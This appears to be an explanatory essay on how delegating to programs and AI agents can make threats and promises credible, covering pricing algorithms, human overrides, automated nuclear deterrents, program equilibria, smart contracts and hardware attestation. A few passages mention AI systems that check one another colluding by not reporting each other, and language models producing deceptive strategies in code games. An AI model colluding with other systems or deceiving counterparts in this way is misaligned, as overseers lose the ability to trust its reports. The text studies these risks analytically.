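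People also lie about delegating. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) describes a version of the game in which the responder cannot check whether the third party really makes the offer or is only a scapegoat. Proposers could send a message about who made the decision, and a significant share falsely claimed to have delegated it. A government or company could similarly claim that a machine controlled a threat when a person still did.

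### What changes when the agent is a program

Schelling's extortionist has to find a thug with the right character and hope that he doesn't lose his nerve. Someone who writes a program can specify the response directly, and the program won't weigh the downsides of carrying it out unless the programmer includes them. But the developer of a trained AI model shapes its behaviour with examples and feedback and may not know exactly what it will do, in which case the model is not quite an agent of known motivation.

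A program is also easier to examine than a person. B's manager had to infer from a pay contract what A's manager would do, but a rival who can read a program, or run a copy of it, can see how it responds to different moves. This makes a threat clearer, but it also lets the rival test thousands of small provocations on a copy of a program that retaliates against attacks and find the largest one that goes unpunished. The rival also needs some assurance that the copy matches the program in use.

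A program can be more complicated than the pay contracts in Fershtman and Judd's model, which depend only on a firm's own profits and sales. The two owners in the first example could each install a program that produces 15 units if the other has installed the same program, and 24 otherwise. If both do, the price is 50 and each firm earns 450. If one owner installs anything else, the other firm produces 24 units, and the owner who deviated can earn at most 324. This solves the owners' dilemma in the same way that flexible lawyers solved the divorcing couple's, but the firms' customers pay a higher price.

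The ability to commit can protect a target as well as strengthen a threat. Even a simpler program could help an owner whose rival hires aggressive managers. Fershtman and Judd noted that a manager with orders to produce a fixed quantity cannot be intimidated, because he doesn't react to the other manager's incentives. They thought owners would avoid such orders when demand is uncertain, since a manager should produce less in a bad year. A program could adjust output to demand without reacting to the rival. If B's program produced 20 in the conditions of the example, A would gain nothing by rewarding sales.

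Secret changes may be a greater problem with programs than with people. An officer told to abandon his standing orders might refuse, or might tell somebody about the change, but an owner with the right password can rewrite a program in seconds without leaving a trace that the other side can see. Locking the program's behaviour does not solve this if the owner can still undo the lock. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), for example, an AI agent must supply a proof that each action respects its contract, and software checks the proof before the action can run. This stops the agent from breaking the contract, but other parties can rely on the result only if the owner cannot replace the contract or switch off the check.

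Delegating to a program can still help a principal who only needs protection from his own impulses. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews behavioural experiments in which participants delegated their decisions to an autonomous agent before a game. Delegation worked as a commitment because participants could not change course during the game, which reduced emotional reactions to what others did. The review also covers research in which delegation led people to act more selfishly and even to cheat.

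### Pricing algorithms

Companies already delegate pricing on a large scale to algorithms that adjust prices in response to competitors' prices, often many times a day. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) describes adopting one as a temporary commitment, which lasts until the seller next updates the algorithm. A review, *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), adds that if algorithms are slow or expensive to change, they can make costly punishments credible. Their speed may also help, because a brief price cut costs the punishing firm less.

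Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, modelled a market in which only one firm has such an algorithm. The rival sets its price at the start of each period to maximise that period's profit. The algorithm can react before the rival can change its price again, and its owner can reprogram it only occasionally. They calculated what speed and commitment are worth in a simple example with two identical firms. The last row gives the result if the firms could agree on the prices that maximise their joint profit.

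| | Algorithmic firm's price | Rival's price | Algorithmic firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither speed nor commitment** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| **Commitment only** | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| **Speed only** | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 |
| **Both** | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 |
| **Collusion** | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Commitment alone adds almost nothing to profit here, but commitment and speed together raise it by 61%. The algorithm's rule is to charge 1.93 if the rival charges 2.15, and otherwise to undercut the rival at whatever price is most profitable. The rival's best alternative is to charge 1.14, to which the algorithm would respond with 1.05. The rival earns about 0.76 either way, so it is willing to charge 2.15.

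Brown and MacKay call this coercion, but the punishment is credible without commitment, because the firm would want to undercut the rival anyway. The firm needs the commitment to assure the rival that it won't undercut a price of 2.15. Once the rival has charged 2.15, the algorithmic firm could cut its own price to about 1.38 and earn about 1.43, and a rival that expected this would never charge 2.15. By using the algorithm, the firm in effect promises not to take advantage of a rival that complies, which is the same kind of promise that a ransomware attacker has trouble making. The rival ends up no worse off than under ordinary competition, and customers pay for the whole gain.

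The rival may respond to the algorithm's instructions without knowing that the algorithm exists. In an extension of the model, the rival only experiments with its own price and watches its profits. Each time it tries a lower price, the algorithm quickly cuts its price too, so the rival gains few customers and learns to keep its price high. Learning this way requires repeated encounters with small stakes, so it would not work for a threat of war.

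All of this assumes that the owner leaves the algorithm alone between updates. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, several of them at the online retailer Zalando, note that managers can often adjust or override the prices these systems set. Most theoretical models leave out these managers, though Leisten's work on algorithmic competition with humans is an exception.

Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, tested how much being able to override a pricing algorithm matters. Their 300 participants played firms that competed in pairs. The cheaper firm sold to all 60 simulated customers, who would each pay up to 4. If the two prices were equal, the firms split the customers. One group of participants set prices by hand. A second group could hand over pricing to an algorithm, but only irrevocably for a whole game. A third could use the same algorithm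 and override its price in any round. The algorithm charged 4 if both firms had charged 4 in the previous round. If the other firm undercut it, it charged 1 until both firms had charged 1, then returned to 4.

A participant who undercut a price of 4 by charging 3 earned 180 in that round instead of 120, but only 30 in the next if both firms then charged 1. That totals 210 over two rounds, compared with 240 for keeping the price at 4. Each game had a 95% chance of continuing after every round, so undercutting was usually a bad idea.

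Participants nevertheless preferred to keep the power to override the algorithm. Between 45% and 86% adopted it, depending on the group and the stage of the experiment, and significantly more did so when they could override it. Many then used the override, and others undercut the algorithm without adopting it, so prices fell and fewer people adopted it in later games. In the first game, prices were highest among participants who could delegate but not override. By the fifth and final game, prices were significantly higher in the group with no algorithm than in either of the other two.

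## How a human override weakens a threat

Many participants in the pricing experiment wanted to keep an override, and many of them used it. Someone who makes a threat through a machine would also like an override, but the target can work out when they would use it. Hammond and colleagues argue that such a threat is credible only to the extent that no human can stop it, which gives people a reason to hand the decision to an AI agent. How strong that reason is depends on how much an override weakens the threat and what the principal risks by giving up the override. A small model with invented numbers gives a rough answer.

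Suppose a principal's machine will do harm worth *H* to a target unless the target pays. Carrying out the threat would cost the principal *C*. If the target refuses, the principal cancels the harm with probability *q*. Refusing therefore costs the target (1 − *q*)*H* on average, and it won't pay more than that. If *H* is 100 and the principal cancels half the time, the target will pay up to 50.

But a principal who can cancel freely has no reason to do so only half the time. Once the target has refused, he loses *C* by going ahead and nothing by cancelling, so he always cancels. Then *q* is 1 and the target pays nothing. Schelling thought the United States had this problem with its nuclear threats. He wrote that it would be hard to keep the Soviets from expecting the Americans to think it over and give them what his children called "one more chance".

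If the principal gives up the override, *q* falls to 0 and the target will pay up to 100. With a machine that makes no mistakes, this has no downside for him, because the target pays and the machine never acts. Real machines make mistakes, so giving up the override is risky.

### What mistakes do to the calculation

A dog that bites trespassers may also bite people who are not trespassing, as Schelling (1980), in *Randomization of Promises and Threats*, pointed out. Let *e* be the probability that the machine starts to act even though the target has paid. The principal may catch the mistake, and the simplest assumption is that he cancels it with the same probability *q*. A target that pays then still suffers the harm with probability (1 − *q*)*e*. It will pay only for the reduction in risk, which is worth

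(1 − *q*)*H* − (1 − *q*)*eH* = (1 − *q*)(1 − *e*)*H*.

The principal receives this payment but loses *C* whenever a mistake goes through, so his average gain is

(1 − *q*)[(1 − *e*)*H* − *eC*].

If the part in square brackets is positive, he does best with *q* = 0, which means having no override at all. If it is negative, he loses on average by making any threat that the machine might really carry out, and he should keep the override. It is positive when

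*e* < *H*/(*H* + *C*).

With *H* = 100, the results are as follows.

| Cost to the principal of carrying out the threat | Removing the override pays if the error rate is below | Average gain without an override at an error rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| **20** | 83% | 98.8 |
| **1,000** | 9% | 89 |
| **10,000** | 1% | −1 |

When *C* is 20, even a machine that goes off wrongly four times in five is slightly better for the principal than no threat. A ransomware gang is probably in this position, since wrecking the files of a victim who has paid does the gang little harm, except that the next victim may be less willing to pay. Schelling mentioned another example, tanks on riot duty. Their crews can't credibly threaten to shoot people who come too close, so some tanks carry a mildly electric bumper that works automatically. A shock given by mistake does little damage, and nobody has to decide whether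 to give each one.

A cost of 10,000 might describe a state whose machine could start a war with an enemy able to retaliate. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014), an excerpt reprinted from his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, describes the extreme case, a computer that would destroy all human life if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. Coding errors aside, it seemed the ideal deterrent against a direct attack. Kahn nevertheless called it totally unsatisfactory, because a failure would kill too many people and leave no chance for anyone to intervene. He thought most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack than buy such a machine, and he was surprised by how unanimously people rejected the idea.

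In *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of Kahn's writings, Wohlstetter (2010) reports that Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, controllable and not prone to accidents. An override makes a deterrent more controllable but less inexorable, so no design can fully satisfy all six criteria. Given such a trade-off, Wohlstetter reports, most people seem to have clearly preferred a system that was vulnerable to a clever attack but secure against accidents over an invulnerable one with a 1% risk of accidental war.

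So the incentive to delegate looks strong where mistakes would do the threatener little harm and weak where they would ruin him. But a principal may underestimate the error rate, *e*. Suppose that *C* is 10,000 and he believes that *e* is 0.1%, so he expects to gain about 90. If the true rate is 2%, he loses 102 on average. Nobody can measure this rate well for nuclear war because, as *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) notes, there is thankfully little data on which to train a system. The paper also describes VRYAN, a Soviet program for estimating the risk of an American first strike. The Soviets fed it selected data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggressiveness.

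The error rate also has to cover the whole time the threat is in force. A rate of 0.1% a year adds up to about 1% over ten years, which is too much when *C* is 10,000, unless the threat keeps bringing in new benefits.

The principal may also ignore harm to others, because *C* includes only his own losses. If *C* is 20 and *e* is 10%, he gains 88 on average. The target loses 90 in payment and 10 from mistakes, so the two together are 12 worse off. If each mistake also did 5,000 of damage to bystanders, the bystanders would lose 500 on average and the principal would still gain 88.

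An override protects the principal from unexpected refusals as well as from mistakes. Schelling gave several reasons why a threat might fail even though most targets would give in. The threatener may have misjudged what this target wants, the target may not have received the message, or the target may be unable to comply. Without an override, the principal loses *C* in each of these cases. Removing the override therefore benefits the principal only if the chance of a mistake or a refusal is below *H*/(*H* + *C*). With *C* = 10,000, one refusal in a hundred is enough to make the threat unprofitable, even if the machine never errs.

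### When the demand is fixed

The principal in this model demands as much as the threat can get him, so he wants either the strongest possible threat or none. But a principal often wants one particular thing, such as a border post or a payment of 30. Schelling analyzed a similar case and concluded that the threat should be just strong enough to succeed. A stronger threat increases the risk from accidents and gains him nothing more.

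Suppose the demand is 30, *C* is 10,000 and *e* is 0.5%. Without an override, the principal collects 30 but loses an average of 50 to mistakes. If something cancels the harm 69% of the time, the target will still pay, because paying reduces its expected loss by about 31. The principal's average loss to mistakes falls to 15.5, so he gains 14.5 overall.

The threatener can't get this result with an ordinary override, because he would use it every time. Schelling wrote that to say one may act is "to confess that one has kept the power of decision". The uncertainty has to come from something the threatener doesn't control, which is the basis of brinkmanship.

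### Kinds of override

A veto before launch may require the machine to get a person's approval, or it may let the machine go ahead unless somebody objects in time. Requiring approval probably weakens a threat more, since the principal can back down by doing nothing. If the machine goes ahead by default, the target has an interest in making sure the principal is awake and reachable.

How well such a veto protects against mistakes depends on the people who hold it. In 1983 a Soviet early warning system falsely reported an American nuclear strike. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided the warning was a computer error and did not report it to his superiors. Twenty years later, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. According to Hammond and colleagues, the system's operators had a minute to override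 it but chose to trust it.

The second case suggests that the model needs separate values of *q* for mistakes and refusals. An operator may trust the machine's judgement that an attack is under way and let a false alarm through, while his government would still cancel a threat it regretted making. The principal would then have a threat that few people believe and a machine that still makes mistakes.

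Under the Soviet Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, an attacker could no longer prevent retaliation by killing the leaders, but somebody still had to decide whether to launch. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, the system used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it found them and had lost its communications link to the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Hammond and colleagues call the system automatic and largely irrevocable, which seems to describe the transfer of authority better than the launch. The official might have found it easier to go ahead than the leaders would have, since much of what the official had to lose might already be gone.

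Other threats take time to carry out, and the principal may be able to stop them partway through. For example, a program might publish a company's stolen files over ten days, with its owner unable to stop it until the end of the third. Even if the company is sure he will stop it then, it suffers three tenths of the harm by refusing, so it will pay up to 30 if the full harm is 100. If the owner's own losses build up at the same rate, a stop that takes effect after 30% of the harm has the same effect in the model as an override that works 70% of the time. The gradual release also gives the company a chance to pay on the second day, which helps an owner whose threat it did not believe at first.

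The power to intervene may instead belong to a third party, such as a hosting company that can shut the agent down or a bank that can freeze the payment. The principal can't make his threat credible by giving up his own override if the target can ask the bank for help. The third party doesn't bear *C*, so *C* gives it less reason than the principal to stop a threat, but it may well want to stop extortion.

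A threatener would ideally have someone who cancels every mistake and nothing else. He could then collect the full 100 and lose nothing to errors. He can't do this himself, because after a refusal he could call the machine's response a mistake. A group that votes on what happened might do it, but a voting rule strict enough to block false alarms also blocks some justified responses. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) examines this trade-off for allies that vote on whether to retaliate. For a coalition of four, it calculates that requiring at least two votes leads to retaliation after about 92% of real attacks. This figure is an average over all the paper's sets of assumed probabilities except one, in which members' judgements are almost random.

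To see how much the rule can matter, suppose a machine asks four people whether the target has refused. Each person independently recognises a real refusal 90% of the time and wrongly reports one 10% of the time when the target has not refused.

| | Acts after a refusal | Acts after compliance | Principal's average gain with *H* = 100, *C* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two votes are enough** | 99.6% | 5.2% | −429 |
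| **All four must agree** | 65.6% | 0.01% | 65 |

Under the unanimous rule, the threat is still worth making even though any of the four people can stop the machine. A threat can therefore be credible even when humans can intervene. This depends on all four people judging what happened, rather than voting on whether they want to carry out the threat.

### People can be credible too

In *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) lists three ways to make a threat or promise credible: reducing one's freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs and manipulating risk. Removing an override is an example of the first. A person who keeps the override can still be credible if cancelling the threat would leave them worse off than carrying it out.

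A reputation for carrying out threats can make an agent's threats credible. Hammond and colleagues point out that to build one, the agent must bear the losses from carrying out its threats and escape later punishment for them, which may often be impractical. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) offers a little evidence that following through works. In its simulated nuclear crises between language models, the few threats that deterred anyone came from players that had already shown they would act.

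Anger or fanaticism can also make a threat credible. Schelling retold Joseph Conrad's story, from *The Secret Agent*, of a chemist who supplies explosives to anarchists. The police leave him alone because he carries explosives in his pocket and they believe he would set them off. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Khrushchev was claiming to have no override, though as far as anyone knew the decision was his. Schelling accepted that such displays can work, but he doubted that a government that has to appear responsible could keep them up. Anger also fades, and Kahn argued, in a passage Wohlstetter reproduces, that a president who calmed down enough to think would see that revenge could not undo the damage.

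Leaders can also make public pledges. They may lose support if they back down, which political scientists call an *audience cost*. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, cite a body of research consistent with audience costs, but find less evidence that these costs are usually large enough to commit a leader. In the model, an audience cost binds a leader only if it is larger than *C*. If backing down would cost him 50, he will carry out a threat that costs 20 but cancel one that costs 1,000.

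This narrows the case for delegating to a machine. A person can often make a threat credible without one if carrying it out would do them little harm, and a machine without an override is too dangerous if carrying out the threat would be ruinous. The machine helps most with threats between these extremes. For example, the leader with 50 at stake can't credibly make the threat that would lose him 1,000 if carried out, but a machine with a 1% error rate could make it for him and gain him 89 on average.

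Sawada and colleagues propose to automate the signals and leave the decision to fight with people. A state often tries to show that it is willing to fight by doing something expensive, such as mobilising troops. Ordinarily the signal has to cost enough that a state that would back down won't copy it. Under their proposal, the state commits to a rule before it knows how much it will care about the dispute. A law or an algorithm then triggers one action if the state turns out to be willing to fight and another if it does not. Because the rule prevents bluffing, the state can use the cheapest two actions that others can tell apart. If the state is likely to be willing to fight, the best rule has it spend money only when it is *not* willing, which reverses the usual meaning of the signal.

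In their model, the defender does better with this rule than with public pledges too weak to prevent bluffing, and war is less likely. Stronger pledges that do prevent bluffing still serve the defender better, though they can increase the risk of war by forcing the defender to fight when it would rather concede. The rule makes a threat more believable only when a human would carry it out. It also requires an algorithm that can measure how much a government cares about a dispute, and a government that can't tamper with the result.

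### Secret and suspected overrides

A principal would most like to keep the override and convince the target that it is gone. Suppose that *C* is 10,000 and *e* is 0.5%. Without an override, he collects 99.5 and loses 50 on average to mistakes. With a secret one he can collect the same 99.5 and cancel the mistakes, so the secret is worth 50 to him. If *C* were only 20, it would be worth 0.1. The target therefore has most reason to suspect a hidden override when the threat would be most dangerous to carry out. (The same suspicion applies to an owner who could secretly rewrite the agent's instructions.)

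Even a mistaken suspicion of a hidden override can make the threat unprofitable. If the target thinks there is a 60% chance of a hidden override that the principal would certainly use, it will pay at most 39.8. A principal who has given up the override still loses 50 to mistakes, so he ends up about 10 worse off than if he had made no threat, even though his error rate is below the threshold in the first table.

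It is unclear whether governments would react to this kind of uncertainty. CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran crisis simulations in 2023 and reported the results in *Algorithmic Stability*. Players were unsure how far a rival power had integrated AI and machine learning, and different levels of AI capability had no observable effect on strategy. But the simulations concerned a rival's use of AI in general, and players might care more about whether anyone could stop a particular weapon.

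The film *Dr. Strangelove* shows the opposite failure, in which the override is gone but the other side doesn't know it. Daniel Ellsberg, who helped draft American nuclear war plans, recounts that the Soviet leader in the film installs a doomsday machine before telling the world about it. A rogue American commander then sends a bomber, and a single nuclear explosion sets the machine off. Because the machine is still secret, it deters nobody, but setting it off by mistake is just as deadly as if everyone knew about it.

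### Agents that others can trick or retrain

Removing the principal's override does little to strengthen the threat if the target can override the machine by fooling it. Schelling noted that a warning system can mistake a seagull for an attacking plane or an attacking plane for a seagull. The variable *e* covers the first kind of error. If the machine also misses a real refusal with probability *m*, the most that the target will pay when there is no override falls to (1 − *e* − *m*)*H*. If *H* is 100, *e* is 1%, and the target can fool the machine 60% of the time, the target will pay at most 39 instead of 99. The principal can make the machine more sensitive to refusals, but it will then raise more false alarms.

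A target might also break into the system. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that a state could hack an automated nuclear system to prevent retaliation, and that others might hack one to start a war between their enemies. They cite war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which many players who could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command systems did so. Disconnecting a system from the internet doesn't guarantee its safety, as the Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility showed. People can also be deceived or bribed, but a target usually can't practise on a copy of a person, as it might with software.

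Anyone who can retrain an agent also has a kind of override. If a company runs its agent on a model that another firm updates, the company may be unable to stop a threat, while the other firm can change how the agent responds when the target refuses. The company has then given up control without gaining the credibility it expected in return. An agent that learns from its dealings with others raises a similar problem, because the target may be able to teach it not to carry out threats.

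### Keeping a veto over threats only

A principal who wants the benefits of cooperation might keep a veto over harmful actions but give up any power to make the agent break its promises. This works in some of the earlier games and fails in others. It works in the divorce example. The husband's flexible lawyer punishes an aggressive wife by being aggressive too, and the husband would never veto this because he would want the same thing at that point. He would be tempted to override the lawyer only when both sides were cooperating, and the agreement survives because he has given up that power.

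In Chicken, the agreement does not survive a human override. The two devices swerve for each other and go straight at anyone else, so a driver without a device has to expect a crash if he also goes straight. But if the device's owner can veto the crash, he will, because he would rather lose 1 than 10. The other driver can then go straight and win. Whether an agreement survives an override depends on whether the principal would want to carry out the punishment that enforces it when the time came.

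States might use the same approach to reassure rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not overwhelm them if AI gave it the power to do so. Its proposals include "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make such an attack difficult or impossible. These commit a state to restraint without adding a threat, so no one has to leave a weapon beyond human control to make them credible.

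However, a veto over harm would not stop every kind of extortion. A ransomware attacker has no way to make a binding promise to restore the files after payment, and this arrangement would give him one.

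## What could make an AI agent's commitment verifiable

To believe an AI agent's threat or promise, another party needs evidence of what the agent will do and whether anyone can change or stop it first. Several devices supply part of this evidence. Some constrain a program's behaviour, while others lock up money or bind the agent's owner, but with nearly all of them someone can still undo the commitment.

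### Programs that read each other

The most direct approach is to let each party read the other's program. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, started from the fact that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. He imagined two people who each submit a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma for them. Each could submit this one:

```
IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(cooperate)
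ELSE DO(defect)
```

P1 and P2 stand for the texts of the two programs. If both people submit this program, the texts match and both programs cooperate. With the payoffs from the divorce example, each person gets 3. If one person submits a different program, the other person's program defects and the one who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called this a *program equilibrium*, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which people choose programs instead of actions.

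He extended the idea to any number of players. Each program compares its text with everyone else's and carries out its part of an agreed plan if they all match. If one player's text differs, the other programs hold that player to the lowest payoff they can impose.

All of this assumes that no owner can swap his program after the comparison. Comparing texts is also brittle, since a single extra space makes two programs count as different. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that if two communities write slightly different versions of this program, they will defect against each other.

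The agents in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) instead try to prove what an opponent's program will do. They can therefore cooperate with programs that look different from their own, and they never cooperate with one that defects against them. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies agents of this kind that can only search for proofs up to a certain length. One of them, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it.

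Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, which seems to require an endless series of proofs about proofs. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, removes the need for this series. If a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. By design, a short proof that the two copies cooperate would make them cooperate, so such a proof exists.

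The same reasoning applies to CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which looks friendlier. A short proof that two copies of CUPOD defect would make them defect, so with a high enough limit on proof length, they do. With a limit of only ten characters, CUPOD cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof is that short. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled the open problem of what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Although these programs are only a few lines long, someone who had read every line could still easily predict the wrong outcome.

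### Agents built on neural networks

Most current AI agents run on neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training. Tennenholtz's program would still work between exact copies, because a computer can check whether two networks' numbers are identical. But reading the numbers reveals little about what a network will do in a given situation. Cooper and colleagues write that it may be difficult or impossible to prove things about the output of a large network.

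They therefore turn to simulation, which requires running the other agent but not understanding it. A program that Oesterheld proposed in 2019 cooperates outright with a small probability. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and cooperates only if the simulated opponent does. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends as soon as a simulated program cooperates outright. If the probability of cooperating outright is 10%, the chain averages nine simulations, and the program cooperates only 10% of the time against an opponent that always defects.

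With three players, each program has two others to simulate. Each simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, so the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many more rounds of simulation to run. With this sequence, simulation can support almost every outcome that comparing texts can. They also prove that without it, simulation cannot support some of those outcomes.

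A company is unlikely to give a competitor a working copy of its agent. The competitor may only be able to question the agent, or may know only that both companies' agents come from the same family of models. Duclaux and colleagues represent this partial transparency by giving each program probabilities for what the other program might be. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation in an evolutionary model, where strategies that earn more become more common. They treat this as a risk because they have in mind AI systems that people use to check one another, and such systems can cooperate by not reporting each other.

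A language model could also commit itself by writing a short program to act for it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs that could read their opponents' code, and both cooperative and deceptive strategies appeared. The other party can examine such a program without understanding the model that wrote it. But the commitment covers only the decisions that the program controls.

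Training a commitment into the model itself has a simpler weakness. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that the user could shut the agent down.

### Escrow and smart contracts

It is easier to make a binding commitment about money than about behaviour. In an *escrow* arrangement, a neutral party holds a payment until the buyer and seller have met certain conditions. A smart contract can replace the neutral party with a program on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. An agent could commit to a payment by publishing a contract and putting the money in it. The recipient can then check the contract and its balance without knowing how the agent works. This is possible today, and Chan and colleagues think that the core technology may need no changes for AI agents.

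Once the contract is running, its creator no longer controls it, but the people who run the blockchain can still undo it together. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, give the example of The DAO, a venture capital fund that existed as a smart contract on Ethereum. In June 2016 an attacker exploited an error in the contract and took more than four million units of Ethereum's currency, then worth about $60 million. Ethereum changed its software to reverse the theft, and the blockchain split in two because some users kept the old version. Most people who regret a contract can't expect such a rescue, but a contract that threatened many users might well provoke one, which makes such a threat less credible.

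A smart contract also needs reliable information. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agreement about the physical condition of a building, which a smart contract can't enforce without a trustworthy digital source of information about that condition. They also hope that agents running AI companies could one day commit not to build systems above a certain capability without sufficient safeguards, if other companies did the same. A smart contract could hold each company's deposit, but somebody would still have to find out what the companies had built.

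### Turning a contract against the other players

Users of a smart contract can publish contracts of their own, although designers usually assume that users will only do what the original contract allows. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) describes publishing a contract before a game as cutting branches off the game tree, the diagram of every move the players could make. A player who wants to make a threat can cut off the branch in which he backs down.

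They show that a player with the only contract is in the same position as the leader in the leader-follower games described earlier. If a second player can publish a contract too, the first player gains more power, because it can use its own contract to punish the second player for publishing the wrong contract.

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) illustrates this with the letters that each new British prime minister writes to submarine commanders, telling them what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Suppose an enemy can learn what the letters say and has already ordered its own submarines to attack if the letters call for retaliation. A letter ordering retaliation would then provoke the attack it was meant to deter.

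The same paper shows how a seller could exploit an escrow contract for selling a digital file. The seller first publishes a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Both sides pay a deposit into the contract, and the buyer also pays the price into it. The seller then submits a file, which the buyer accepts or disputes. If the buyer disputes it, the contract compares the file with the fingerprint, and whoever was wrong loses their deposit. Suppose the price is 50, each deposit is 20, and the file is worth 80 to the buyer and costs the seller nothing to supply.

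| | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| **Right file, buyer accepts** | +30 | +50 |
| **Right file, buyer disputes** | +10 | +50 |
| **Wrong file, buyer accepts** | −50 | +50 |
| **Wrong file, buyer disputes** | 0 | −20 |

Without other contracts, the buyer would dispute a wrong file and accept the right one, so the seller would send the right one. But the seller can first publish a second contract that sends the wrong file unless the buyer commits to disputing the right one. The buyer then gets 10 if he commits and 0 if he refuses, so he agrees to make a false complaint that costs him 20.

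The seller gains nothing from this, so he would attack only if he likes to harm others when he loses nothing by it. The attack also works only on a buyer who can commit by publishing a contract. The seller sends the file before the buyer decides whether to complain, so he can respond to that decision only if the buyer has fixed it in advance.

In this simplified version, a deposit above 30 would also protect the buyer, because he would then rather lose the sale. In the full version, where the parties can submit garbage, Landis and Schwartzbach find that no deposit is large enough. They analyse another escrow contract that resists such attacks. It sends disputes to an arbitrator who sometimes makes mistakes, so a seller who forces a false complaint might lose the case.

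Contracts can also help one group gain at another's expense. Users of a blockchain bid for space in the next block of transactions, and the miner who assembles the block collects the bids. Landis and Schwartzbach's work on side contracts shows that one user could publish a contract that gets his own transaction into the block for almost nothing and makes most of the others enter a lottery for the remaining space. All the users benefit and the miner loses. The attack works if the highest bidders don't value the space much more than the middle ones do. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) describes a game between popsicle vendors in which one vendor publishes a contract and everyone else does best by complying with it.

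These are mathematical results about rational players, not records of actual attacks, though Landis and Schwartzbach warn in both papers that contracts already in use may be vulnerable. An agent can't always check whether a contract is vulnerable before joining it. A fast method exists for two-player games in which both players can see every move, but in general the problem is too hard for a computer to solve in a reasonable time.

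### Hardware that shows which program is running

Reading a program doesn't prove that it is the one running. Some processors can use *remote attestation* to provide evidence of which program is running. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip. When a program starts, the chip computes the program's fingerprint. The other party sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns a statement that contains the number and the fingerprint, signed with the secret key. The number shows that the statement is new, and the signature shows that it came from a genuine chip. The other party can then compare the fingerprint with that of the program it read.

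Chips with this feature have been on sale for years, and cloud companies rent out machines that use them, but using them to make AI agents' threats and promises credible is still largely a proposal. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* lists trusted hardware among the technologies that could let people delegate more sophisticated commitments to machines. It also mentions tamper-proof recordings from self-driving cars' sensors, which could serve as evidence after an accident. Similar recordings might give smart contracts some of the information they lack about the physical world.

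Attestation only shows what was running at the time of the check. Afterward, the owner can switch the machine off or give the task to a different program. Attestation is more useful when combined with escrow. If an account accepts instructions only from the attested program, the owner can still stop that program but can't collect the money by running another one.

The other party also has to trust the manufacturer, which could sign a false statement. Researchers have extracted secret keys from commercial processors more than once, and anyone who has such a key can falsely certify that a program is running. An owner who keeps the chip in his own building has the best opportunity to extract its key, and more reason to try if he has a great deal to gain. If the program is a neural network, its fingerprint identifies the network but doesn't show what it will do.

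### Successor agents and certificates

An agent that others can't understand could hand a decision to a simpler agent that they can inspect. Suppose two companies negotiate through neural networks that neither will show the other. The companies could agree on a short set of instructions, let engineers from both sides inspect a program that follows them, and give that program control of their deposits. The original agents' motives would then matter less, because the program decides what happens to the deposits.

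For AI agents this is still only an idea, and it has an obvious gap because the original agent keeps whatever it doesn't hand over. It could give its successor 100 and order it to cooperate, while using a second account to work against the agreement. Inspecting the instructions is also less informative if the successor is another language model. Cooper and colleagues suggest treating prompts as programs, but the other party would have to predict how the model will interpret them.

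The parties could leave the inspection to a third party. Chan and colleagues propose certificates that might state which tools an agent can use, how much autonomy it has, or how it handles sensitive information. They advise against certifying more than anyone can feasibly know, and doubt that anyone can usefully say whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint. A claim about future behaviour may also become outdated as the agent continues to operate.

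Certifiers can fail too. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. Chan and colleagues cite evidence from Edelman that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than websites without it.

### Legal contracts and reputation

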